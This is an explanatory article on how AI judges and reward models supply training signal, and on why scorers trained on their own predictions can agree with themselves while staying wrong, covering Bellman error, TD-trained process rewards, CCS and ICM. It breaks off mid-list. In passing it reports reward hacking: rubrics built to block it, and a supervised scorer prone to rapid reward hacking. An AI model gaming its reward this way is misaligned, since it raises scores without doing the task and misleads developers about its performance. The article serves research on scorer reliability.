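# Self-consistency and error in AI judges and reward models trained on their own predictions

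## How AI judges and reward models supply the training signal

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on answers scored by a model rather than a person. A developer starts with a model that can already follow instructions, collects several of its answers to a prompt, scores them with a second model, and adjusts the first so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The second model is often a copy of the first. RLAIF grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the scores are based on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. Bai and colleagues introduced the AI version in 2022 as Constitutional AI, in which a language model used a written list of principles to choose the less harmful of two answers, and no person labelled answers for harmlessness.

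Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and treat it as a distribution over answers to a prompt. The scorer, which evaluates those answers, may be an AI judge or a reward model. An AI judge is a language model that gives a verdict on an answer or a pair of answers. A reward model is fitted to labels or preferences and returns a number. A true label comes from a source independent of the scorer, such as an answer key, a unit test or an expert, while a pseudo-label comes from a model and is treated as true in training. If a scorer learns from its own pseudo-labels, its outputs can come to agree with each other and still be wrong.

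### One step of training

One example problem is to find the original price of a coat that costs 80 dollars after a 20% discount. The answer is 100 dollars, because 80 is four fifths of 100. A tempting but wrong method is to add 20% back onto 80, which gives 96.

The policy first samples a batch of answers to the coat problem, with enough randomness that some end in 100 and some in 96. An AI judge then compares the answers or grades them one by one. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, distinguishes two ways developers can use the verdicts. They can fit a reward model to them as preference labels, or pass them directly to the policy as reward.

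The simplest way to update the policy is rejection sampling. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) describes the process: the developer ranks the answers, keeps the best one and fine-tunes the policy on it as ordinary training text. People do the first round of ranking, and a preference model fitted to their choices does the rest. Reinforcement learning proper uses low scores as well as high ones, so it needs a numerical score for every answer.

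The usual way to get numbers out of comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, give it in the form that language-model training uses:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of an answer. The left-hand side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the 100-dollar answer has a score of 1.2 and the 96-dollar answer 0.2, the difference is 1, and the predicted probability that the labeller picks the 100-dollar answer is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$.

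Fitting means choosing the reward model's parameters $\phi$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ the winner, $y_l$ the loser, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average. A lead of 1 point for the winner gives a loss of 0.31 on that pair, and a lead of 3 points brings it down to 0.05. Only differences count, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing. And $y_w$ is whichever answer the labeller picked. Had the AI judge picked 96, the fit would have reached the same 0.05 by scoring the wrong answer three points higher.

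With scores in hand, the developer updates the policy. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026) calls the following a standard objective for this stage:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts, $\pi$ is the policy, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. The first term is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under $\pi$ of $\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$, which is zero when the policy and reference agree and grows as they become more different. The constant $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

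Suppose the reference model answers 100 in 40% of its attempts at the coat problem and 96 in the other 60%, and the scorer gives a reward of 1 for 100 and 0 for 96. Shifting the policy to 90% and 10% raises the average reward by 0.5. Counting only final answers, the divergence from the reference model is about 0.55, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.055, which is less than the gain in reward. A scorer that rewarded 96 instead would shift the policy toward 96. In either case, the penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model.

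In the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, the previous round's policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, generates $K$ answers to each problem. The developers subtract the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and train the new policy, $\pi_\theta$, so that $\tau \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{old}})$ matches the difference. Answers with above-average rewards for their group become more probable, and a larger $\tau$ makes the change smaller.

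### Scalar reward models, prompted judges and trained judges

A scalar reward model is a language model with one extra linear layer, which turns the final internal state into a single score without an explanation. A prompted judge is a language model instructed to assess an answer but not trained specifically for that task. A trained reasoning judge, often called a generative reward model, writes out an assessment before its verdict and is trained to reach verdicts that match a set of labels.

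Mahan and colleagues compared all of these in 2024 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When prompted for only a verdict, the model matched the preference labels in the UltraFeedback dataset 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Having it reason first and taking a majority vote over 32 attempts raised agreement to 68%. The scalar reward model and the best trained judges reached 73 to 74%. These figures are now dated, but the order of development still holds. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) traces judge-building from prompting, through fine-tuning on examples and preferences, to reinforcement learning on the judge itself.

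That last stage needs targets for the judge, but these don't have to be true labels. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) had several frontier models score each sample answer on every criterion and used the median score as the target. The training checks only the judge's final structured output, not its free-form reasoning. The reward is "verifiable" in that a program can compute it, but it largely measures agreement with other models.

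Criteria of this sort make up a rubric, a checklist for one prompt. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) gives the common way to turn a checklist into a reward:

$$s(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{k} w_k a_k}{\sum_{k} w_k}$$

with $a_k$ equal to 1 if the judge finds item $k$ satisfied and 0 if not, and $w_k$ a positive weight fixed in advance. A rubric for the coat problem might give weight 3 to a correct final price, 1 to showing the working and 1 to stating the currency. A tidy solution that ends in 96 dollars should score 2/5. One mistaken tick on the first item lifts it to a perfect 1.

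Training a judge tends to make it a better source of reward, but the advantage can disappear as the policy continues to learn. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares policies that learned from trained and off-the-shelf judges, all at 4 billion parameters, using Elo, a chess rating in which higher scores mean more wins. When the judges gave only a verdict, the trained judge's policy peaked at 961, compared with 476 for the off-the-shelf judge's policy. When the judges reasoned first, the trained judge's policy peaked at 803 but then fell to 501, below the off-the-shelf judge's policy, which scored 542 at the same step.

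### How a scorer's predictions come back as targets

In the setups described so far, the labels come from outside the scorer, even when another model makes them. There are four common ways that a scorer ends up training on its own predictions instead.

The simplest form of self-training starts with a reward model and unlabelled pairs of answers. For example, the model compares two solutions to a problem about the price of a coat and assigns a 73% probability that the one answering $96 is better. The developer keeps the pairs on which the model is confident, treats its preferences as certain labels, adds these pairs to the training set, and retrains the model. The model then assigns a 95% probability to the same preference. The loss has fallen, but retraining added no information about the coat's actual price.

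Scorers that grade a solution line by line can do something similar within one solution. A value model estimates, for each partial solution $s_t$, the chance $V(s_t)$ that it will end in a correct answer. Waiting for the end is slow and noisy, so developers bootstrap by building the target for $V(s_t)$ from the model's own estimate one line later, $V(s_{t+1})$, plus any reward earned in between. Suppose a solution uses the wrong method, computing 20% of 80 on one line and adding the resulting 16 to 80 on the next. Its true chance of success is close to zero. If the value model predicts 0.9 after both lines, its residual (prediction minus target) at the first line is zero, even though its true error is close to 0.9. A true label at the last line can correct this, but the correction moves back one line at a time.

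Majority voting needs no separate scorer. The policy answers the same problem several times, and the developer uses the most common answer as the key. If six of ten answers to the coat problem are 96 and four are 100, the key is 96, so the six wrong answers earn a reward of 1 and the four right ones earn 0. The method is sound in principle because careless slips tend to produce different answers, while correct working leads to the same one. It fails on the coat problem because most of the attempts use the same wrong method.

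Last, a model can judge its own answers. *AudioRSI* (2026), on models that reason about sound, uses a copy of the policy as critic and compares each of $K$ answers with all the others:

$$R_{\text{self}}(s^{(k)}) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k} r(s^{(k)}, s^{(j)})$$

where $r$ is the critic's verdict on a pair. The developers then add this to a check of the final answer, $R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha R_{\text{self}}$, with $\alpha$ weighting the critic. The check makes a large difference. Take four coat answers, two of each kind, and a critic that picks 96 over 100 every time, with a win counting 1 and a loss 0. The wrong answers get a self-score of at least 2/3 and the right ones at most 1/3. With the outcome check worth 1 and $\alpha = 0.5$, the right answers still total at least 1 and the wrong ones at most 0.5. Without the check, the order flips.

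### Agreement is not accuracy

Self-consistency is agreement of a model's outputs with each other, or of its predictions with targets built from its own predictions. Accuracy is agreement with true labels. Suppose a judge looks at 100 answers to the coat problem:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (100 dollars) | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Wrong (96 dollars) | 45 | 15 | 60 |
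| Total | 81 | 19 | 100 |

The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, here 36 of 40, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 45 of 60, or 75%. The judge's accuracy is 51%, since 36 acceptances and 15 rejections are right of its 100 verdicts. If the judge runs again on the same answers and returns the same verdict on 97 of them, its self-consistency is 97%, but its accuracy is still 51%.

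The two rates provide information that accuracy alone does not. A judge that accepts every answer has a false-positive rate of 100%, but it is 95% accurate when the policy is right 95% of the time. The acceptance rate can also mislead. A judge that passes 81% of the answers when 40% are correct has a judge-truth gap of 41 points. All of these measures except the acceptance rate require an answer key.

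### Why developers use judges, and where

Math problems come with answer keys and competition programming problems come with tests, but a research report has neither. In its launch post for K2, Moonshot's Kimi team gave writing such a report as an example of a task where the model acts as its own critic. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in the Google DeepMind post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, call such tasks "fuzzy" and argue that almost every task is partly fuzzy, since even code that passes its tests should also be maintainable. They also give a practical reason to use AI judges, which is that a single attempt by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens, the word-sized units in which models process text, and no person can grade that quickly. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, add that expert labels are expensive and that human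 feedback may carry less information as models approach the level of their graders. The drawback of using an AI judge is that training depends strongly on the judge's quality, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes of rubric rewards.

Published training recipes increasingly use judges that are closely related to the policy being trained. For Kimi K2, Moonshot first used preference data to train the model to judge answers. During reinforcement learning, the model acted as its own critic, ranking its answers in pairs against several rubrics. Some of these rubrics were written to block reward hacking, where an answer raises the score without doing the task better. Moonshot kept updating the critic on fresh answers to problems with verifiable rewards, so an answer key can correct its judgment on something like the coat problem. Essays have no comparable check, so the design relies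 on those corrections also improving how the critic judges essays.

Moonshot used generative reward models more widely in a later model, Kimi K2.5. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), they supplemented verified rewards with graded scores for chat assistants, coding agents, search agents and agents that produce documents and other artifacts. Moonshot used several alternative rubrics to keep the policy from overfitting to one. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaced scalar reward models on hard-to-verify tasks with the policy network itself, and applied reinforcement learning to the network's judging as well as its answering. DeepSeek's own assessment is that this arrangement produces "highly robust scoring" from a small set of human annotations.

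However, judges have not replaced answer keys. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek focused on generating verifiable tasks with reference solutions, and attributed essentially all of the gains to the scale, variety and verifiability of that data and its practice environments. But a reference solution written by a model is still a pseudo-label until something independent of the model has checked it.

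## How a small training loss can hide a large error

A scorer's training loss measures its residuals (prediction minus target), not its true error (prediction minus truth). The two are equal when the targets are true labels, but differ when the targets include the scorer's own predictions, by an amount that can be derived with simple algebra.

In the extreme case, the target for each input is the scorer's own last prediction, so the difference between them is zero and so is the loss. Suppose one scorer gives 96 dollars, the wrong answer to the coat problem, a 90% chance of being correct, and another gives it a 1% chance. Both have zero loss, so the loss can't be used to tell them apart, and training on these targets changes neither scorer.

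### Mixing in some true labels

Most training includes some outside information. Let $f(x)$ be the scorer's current prediction for an input $x$, let $y(x)$ be the true label, and let the target be a blend in which the true label has a share $L$:

$$t(x) = (1-L)\,f(x) + L\,y(x)$$

Write $e = f(x) - y(x)$ for the true error. Subtracting the target from the prediction gives the residual:

$$f(x) - t(x) = L\,e$$

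If the next round of training fits the target $t(x)$ exactly, the new error is $t(x) - y(x) = (1-L)\,e$. So the residual is only a fraction $L$ of the current error $e$, and each round removes just that fraction.

Suppose, for illustration, that $L = 0.1$ and $e = 0.5$, meaning that the scorer gives a wrong answer a 50% chance of being right. The squared residual is 0.0025 and the squared error is 0.25, which is $1/L^2 = 100$ times larger. One round reduces the error to 0.45, and it takes 22 rounds to get below 0.05. The ratio stays at 100 throughout, so the loss curve falls smoothly but is far below the squared error at every point.

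The error shrinks only at inputs that have labels. Elsewhere $L$ is zero, so the residual is zero and the error doesn't change. For example, a scorer might have an error of 0.5 on each of 1,000 prompts, with true labels as targets for 100 of them and its own predictions as targets for the other 900. A perfect fit brings the loss to zero on all 1,000, but the average squared error is still 0.225 because the error on the 900 unlabeled prompts hasn't changed.

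This calculation treats every input separately, but correcting a neural network's prediction on one prompt also changes its predictions on similar prompts. Self-training depends on this effect, and how well it works is an empirical question.

### A reward model that labels its own data

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, ran experiments on four preference datasets. They trained a reward model on 15% of the available labels, then had it score the remaining pairs of answers on a scale from 0 to 1. People labeled three of the datasets, and GPT-4 labeled the fourth, UltraFeedback.

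The method first keeps pairs where one answer scores above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. Once too few pairs pass, it switches to pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.3, which brings in answers of more similar quality. The developers then retrain the model on its own preferences in these pairs and the earlier pairs. The training loss penalises the model unless the preferred answer's score is higher by a set margin. The process stops when too few pairs pass either filter. On one dataset, "too few" meant fewer than about 600 predictions.

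Accuracy here is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model gives the labelled winner the higher score. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

| Dataset | Trained on 15% of labels | After self-training | Trained on all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness) | 56.9% | 68.6% | 70.5% |
| Summarize | 58.0% | 68.4% | 68.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 62.5% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Stack Overflow | 69.0% | 70.8% | 69.0% |

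Across three models and all four datasets, the average gain was a substantial 7.88 percentage points, so training a model on its own predictions can help. This is partly because the training targets are more decisive than the predictions. Turning scores of 0.58 and 0.42 into a firm preference pushes them apart, and doing this for thousands of pairs changes the network's predictions on other inputs. If most of the confident preferences are right, the network can learn the pattern they share and override scattered mistakes. As with majority voting, this fails when the mistakes have a common cause.

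The gains also varied from round to round. The first round of self-training added 4.54 points on average. The second added the least of any round, and it lowered the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on UltraFeedback. Huang and colleagues attribute this to too many easy pairs, and moving to harder pairs in the third round brought further improvement. They could detect the drop because they had held-out labels. They also tried three values of each confidence threshold and chose among them by measured performance.

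Their convergence argument depends on labels in a similar way. It assumes that the initial model beats chance and that its confident predictions are right more than half the time, and concludes that accuracy never falls from one round to the next. But a model that is 70% accurate could get worse by training on pseudo-labels that are 60% accurate, and the drop on UltraFeedback shows that improvement isn't always steady in practice. The paper says that a rigorous theoretical analysis is still needed.

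### What comparisons leave undetermined

Reward models fitted to pairs have another source of hidden error, which remains even if every label is correct. Since the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences, it doesn't change when a developer adds the same number $c(x)$ to the score of every answer to a prompt:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$$

Since $c(x)$ can differ between prompts, a fit to 1,000 prompts leaves 1,000 constants undetermined. The network's starting weights make some constants more likely than others, but the labels don't.

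This is mostly harmless in policy training. For a given prompt, the constant adds the same amount to the average reward whatever the policy does, so it doesn't change which policy is best. An update like Moonshot's, which subtracts the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt, cancels the constant.

The constant does matter when a developer compares scores across prompts or accepts every answer above a fixed threshold. The first filter in Huang and colleagues' method is such a threshold. A pair with scores of 0.58 and 0.42 passes, while a pair with scores of 0.78 and 0.62 doesn't, even though both have the same gap and the same pairwise loss. The choice of pseudo-labels therefore depends partly on the constant, which the comparisons don't determine.

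Labels on single answers can remove the ambiguity. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) trains a model to score reasoning steps, using labels for whether each solution reaches the correct answer and, if it doesn't, where the first mistake occurs. The scores are probabilities that mean the same thing in every solution, so a developer can compare them across samples.

### Values built on later values

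Value models can have small residuals and large errors for a different reason, which is that bootstrapping puts their own later estimates into the targets. The standard way to write this down is the Bellman equation, which says that the value of acting now is the reward received now plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',a')\big]$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $a$ is an action, and $r$ is the immediate reward. The next situation is $s'$, and $a'$ is the action the policy $\pi$ chooses there. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For a language model solving a problem, $s$ could be the solution so far and $a$ the next line.

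Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, studied how far an estimate $Q$ can satisfy this equation and still be wrong. They compare the Bellman error $\epsilon$, which is the difference between the two sides of the equation when $Q$ replaces the true value, with the value error $\Delta$, which is the distance from the truth:

$$\epsilon(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\big]$$

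$$\Delta(s,a) = Q(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a)$$

A developer can compute the Bellman error from recorded steps, at least when the environment is deterministic. The value error requires the true values, which are usually unavailable. To relate them, substitute $Q = Q^\pi + \Delta$ into the Bellman error. The true values satisfy the Bellman equation, so they drop out, leaving

$$\epsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s',a')\big]$$

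The Bellman error is the difference between the error at the current step and the discounted error at the next step. If both are large and have the same sign, they mostly cancel.

At a discount of 0.99, an estimate that is too high by 1 everywhere has a Bellman error of only 0.01. An estimate that is too high or too low by 1 at random has an average absolute Bellman error of 1. Both are equally far from the truth, but the uniformly biased one has a much lower loss. An estimate that is too high by 100 everywhere also has a Bellman error of 1, the same as the random one, though it is a hundred times further off.

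Running the relation forward along the policy's path gives the value error as a sum of Bellman errors:

$$\Delta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\epsilon_0 + \gamma\,\epsilon_1 + \gamma^2\epsilon_2 + \dots\big]$$

where $\epsilon_k$ is the Bellman error $k$ steps later. The weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at a discount of 0.99. If $C$ is the average absolute Bellman error over the situations that the policy visits, then

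$$\frac{C}{1+\gamma} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}|\Delta| \;\le\; \frac{C}{1-\gamma}$$

With $C = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the average value error can range from about 0.5 to 100. A Bellman error of zero in every situation the policy can reach does guarantee a value error of zero, but this range is too wide for comparing two models by their losses.

The guarantee also requires data on every relevant step. Fujimoto and colleagues show what goes wrong without it using an example with two situations, $s_0$ and $s_1$. The only action leads from $s_0$ to $s_1$, and every reward is zero, so all the true values are zero. The dataset records that step and nothing after it. If $Q(s_0) = C$ and $Q(s_1) = C/\gamma$, where $C$ is any number, the Bellman error on the recorded step is $C - \gamma \cdot C/\gamma = 0$, but the value of $s_0$ is wrong by $C$. If instead $Q(s_0) = 0$ and $Q(s_1) = -C/\gamma$, the Bellman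 error is $C$, but the value of $s_0$ is correct.

A single step missing from the training data allows infinitely many wrong solutions with zero loss. Such gaps are common when the data come from a policy other than the one being evaluated.

### Small Bellman errors in practice

Because these examples may seem contrived, the same paper also runs tests on five simulated robot tasks, including a running half-cheetah and a walking humanoid. The simulator is deterministic, so Bellman errors can be computed exactly, and running the target policy gives estimates of the true values.

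Fujimoto and colleagues compared three ways to fit a value model. Bellman residual minimisation (BRM) adjusts both sides of the Bellman equation to make them match. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) computes its targets from a frozen copy of the model, updates only the prediction, and periodically refreshes the copy. Monte Carlo fitting skips the Bellman equation and trains on the observed total rewards.

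With a million steps of on-policy data, BRM generally had the lowest Bellman error, followed by FQE and then Monte Carlo. But BRM typically had the highest value error. The researchers also trained each method on one complete run and found ratios of value error to Bellman error near both ends of the theoretical range.

For off-policy data, they added increasing amounts of noise to the policy that collected the dataset and compared BRM with FQE. The results on the humanoid task were striking. In this table, the Bellman error is a mean square, and the value error is a fraction of the average true value:

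| Data | BRM Bellman error | BRM value error | FQE Bellman error | FQE value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Noise 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| Noise 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 633.68 | 0.09 |
| Noise 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

At the highest noise level, BRM's Bellman error was almost 7,000 times lower than FQE's, but its value error was six times higher. FQE had the lower value error on every off-policy dataset in all five tasks.

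The difference comes from how the methods treat the next step's value. BRM can change that value to match the current one, as in the two-situation example. FQE moves its predictions toward fixed targets, so each round helps if those targets are more accurate than the predictions. This depends on the network generalising well to steps missing from the data. FQE's loss is no better than the Bellman error as a measure of accuracy.

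Among models trained by the same method and tested on-policy, however, Bellman error and value error were strongly correlated. A falling Bellman error can therefore be a useful sign of progress within one on-policy training run. Bellman error becomes misleading when a developer uses it to choose between methods or measures it on incomplete data.

### Scores for reasoning steps

Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, can have the same problem when their targets include their own later scores. Reasoning tasks end, so developers can leave out the discount. With $\gamma = 1$ and no reward before the end, the error at the start is the sum of the residuals along the way plus any error in the final score.

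Suppose the first line of a solution contains a fatal mistake and 50 more lines follow. The true chance of success is zero throughout. The scorer gives 0.50 after the mistake, 0.49 one line later, and so on down to 0 at the final answer, where a true label has already corrected it. Every residual is 0.01, but the error after the first line is 0.5. The squared residual is therefore only 0.0001, while the squared error is 0.25. If the residuals had independent random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the typical error would be about 0.07.

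Further training corrects this error slowly. If each line's target is the next line's score, one perfect round of fitting lowers the first score from 0.50 to 0.49. Using the score three lines later as the target lowers it to 0.47, so removing the whole error takes 17 rounds instead of 50.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *TDRM*, trained process reward models with targets of this general form. For each target, they combined the rewards for the next one to three steps with the model's own score for the step after them, then clipped the result to between 0 and 1. This is temporal-difference (TD) learning, where the TD error is the Bellman error computed on a single observed step. The training data include correctness labels for the intermediate steps, so the targets don't depend only on the model's own predictions.

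The resulting model had an average TD error of 0.174, compared with 0.281 for a model trained directly on the step labels. Its scores also changed less between similar neighbouring steps. These results show that the rewards are smoother and more consistent, as the researchers say, but they don't measure how far the scores are from the true chance of success. A scorer that gave 0.5 to every step of every solution would be perfectly smooth, and with no discount or intermediate rewards it would have zero TD error everywhere except at the end.

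To measure that distance, the developer would have to restart the policy from a given step, let it finish many times, and count the correct answers. Sixteen attempts would estimate the chance of a correct answer with a standard error of at most 0.125. Doing this at every step of a 50-step solution would take 800 attempts, which helps explain the appeal of bootstrapping.

Zhang and colleagues do have more direct evidence that the scores are useful, from tests that use true labels, though the improvements are modest. They used the scorers to choose the best of 1,024 solutions to each problem in MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. They tried two base models for the scorer. With one, the TD-trained version picked correct solutions 58.4% of the time and the conventional version 56.2%. With the other, the TD-trained version was slightly ahead when choosing among 1,024 solutions but slightly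 behind among 128.

It is also not always clear what a step score should measure. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that the correctness of the steps so far and the chance of eventual success may be unrelated. A policy can write a correct first line for the coat problem but then usually add 20% to the wrong number. It can also make a mistake and correct it two lines later. A score that is right by one standard may be badly wrong by the other, so mixing step labels with predictions of future success makes the true error harder to define.

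### How outside signals remove the error

These scores work much better as a training reward when they are combined with checked answers. Zhang and colleagues gave the process score a weight of 0.2 and a rule-based check of the final answer a weight of 0.8. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 47.6% with this mixture and 44.9% with the check alone. It was 27.5% in a run that appears to use only the process score, lower than the model's 31.5% before training. The process score alone did worse than the check alone in seven of the eight models, and the mixture gave the best average in all eight. Performance fell when the weight of the process score was above or below 0.2.

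*StraTA* (2026) takes a similar approach to agents that identify their own bad steps, giving the self-assessment a small weight alongside a reward for completing the task. The researchers checked the self-assessments by having GPT-5.5 judge the same steps, and agreement rose from 72.6% to 90.1% over the first 50 training steps. This is better evidence than a falling loss, because GPT-5.5 did not produce the self-assessments. However, GPT-5.5 is also an AI judge, so any mistakes the two models share would count as agreement. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, recommends several safeguards for learning from self-critique, including critics built on different models and, where available, external validation.

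A scorer can be good even if its training uses no outside signals. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a scorer trained without step labels or checked final answers. The method inserts "correct" or "incorrect" markers between the steps of a solution and estimates where the first error is from the probabilities a language model assigns to those markers. It then trains a dedicated scorer to maximise the resulting plausibility score.

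This scorer was competitive with several supervised ones at choosing the best of eight solutions. It was also more robust as a reward for training policies than a supervised scorer, which was prone to rapid reward hacking. Evidently the language model already contained a good deal of information about errors in reasoning. But the training objective measures only how plausible the error positions are according to that model, so showing that the scorer worked required tests against correct answers.

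The Kimi team kept updating Kimi K2's critic on verifiable problems, so the share $L$ in the blended target is above zero for maths and competition programming but zero for research reports. Whether this training reduces the critic's errors on reports depends on their cause. If the critic overrates confident prose, maths solutions that are confident but wrong can expose the fault, and the correction may carry over to reports. A tendency to approve reports with invented citations has no obvious counterpart in a maths problem, so the critic could keep it even with zero loss on every verifiable task.

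## Training judges to agree with themselves

The self-trained scorers described so far used their own predictions as labels. A related group of methods instead rewards a judge when its verdicts on related questions are consistent. True statements can't contradict each other, so training a judge to be consistent may also make its verdicts more accurate. Whether it does depends on which verdicts have to agree and on what the model knew before this training.

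### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). CCS trains a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. The developer turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, $x^+$ with the answer "yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "no", and the probe gives each statement a probability $p$ of being true. The loss over $n$ questions is

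$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big)$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by assigning 0.5 to every statement, so the second term adds a penalty of 0.25 per question if it does. Before training, the researchers normalise the activations for the "yes" and "no" statements separately, which makes it harder for the probe to rely on which word a statement ends with.

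Across six models and ten question-answering datasets, CCS was 4 percentage points more accurate on average than asking the model directly. It also stayed accurate when prompts encouraged the model to give wrong answers. However, the loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two outputs means "true". Burns and colleagues evaluated CCS using whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, which requires some true labels.

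A small example shows why. The coat in the earlier problem originally cost 100 dollars, and the tempting wrong answer is 96. Here are the probabilities that three probes might give to two statements and their negations:

| Statement | Truth | Accurate probe | Flipped probe | Probe that accepts any price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coat cost 100 dollars | True | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The coat did not cost 100 dollars | False | 0 | 1 | 0 |
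| The coat cost 96 dollars | False | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The coat did not cost 96 dollars | True | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three have a loss of exactly zero, but their accuracies are 100%, 0% and 50%.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, proved that a probe can achieve zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. Let $h(q)$ assign 0 or 1 to each question arbitrarily, and define a probe by $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$. The first term of the loss is then $[h - (1 - (1-h))]^2 = 0$, and the second is $\min\{h, 1-h\}^2 = 0$ because either $h$ or $1-h$ is always zero. With $n$ questions there are $2^n$ such probes, all with the same loss of zero.

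The proof allows the probe to compute any function, but a real probe can only detect properties that are easy to read from the activations. This is why CCS can work on ordinary datasets, where truth may be one of the most prominent differences between statements. To test what happens when something else is more prominent, Farquhar and colleagues added irrelevant words or a fictional character's opinion to some of the prompts. The probes often learned to detect these additions instead of truth.

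One true label would rule out the flipped probe in the table but not the probe that accepts any price. Further logical constraints can also help. If the candidate prices are 100, 96 and 64 dollars, a flipped probe accepts both 96 and 64, which is impossible because only one price can be correct, but a probe that accepts only 96 still passes.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, combine constraints like this with a test of how well a model can predict each label from the others. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for labels for a whole dataset and then fine-tunes the model on them. It scores a labelled dataset $D$ by

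$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big) - I(D)$$

The sum measures mutual predictability. To compute each of its terms, the developer puts the other labelled examples in the prompt and records the probability that the model gives to the remaining label $y_i$. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as marking two solutions with different final answers as both correct, or ranking A above B and also B above A. The constant $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the sum and $I(D)$.

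Predictability alone would favour labelling every solution "correct", because each label would be easy to guess from the others. Penalising contradictions discourages this, but high predictability can outweigh the penalty. If the model predicts each of four labels with probability 0.9, the logs sum to −0.42, whereas with probability 0.6 they sum to −2.04. At $\alpha = 1$, the more predictable labelling would still score higher if it contained one contradiction and the other had none.

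A dataset with $n$ yes-or-no labels has $2^n$ possible labellings, so ICM searches through them by simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse labelling in order to escape a dead end:

1. Give random labels to a handful of examples and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick an example and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts another one, try the consistent alternatives and keep the one with the highest $U$.
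4. Accept the change if $U$ goes up. If it goes down by $\Delta$, accept it with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$.
5. Lower the temperature $T$, so that the search accepts fewer bad changes, and repeat from step 2.

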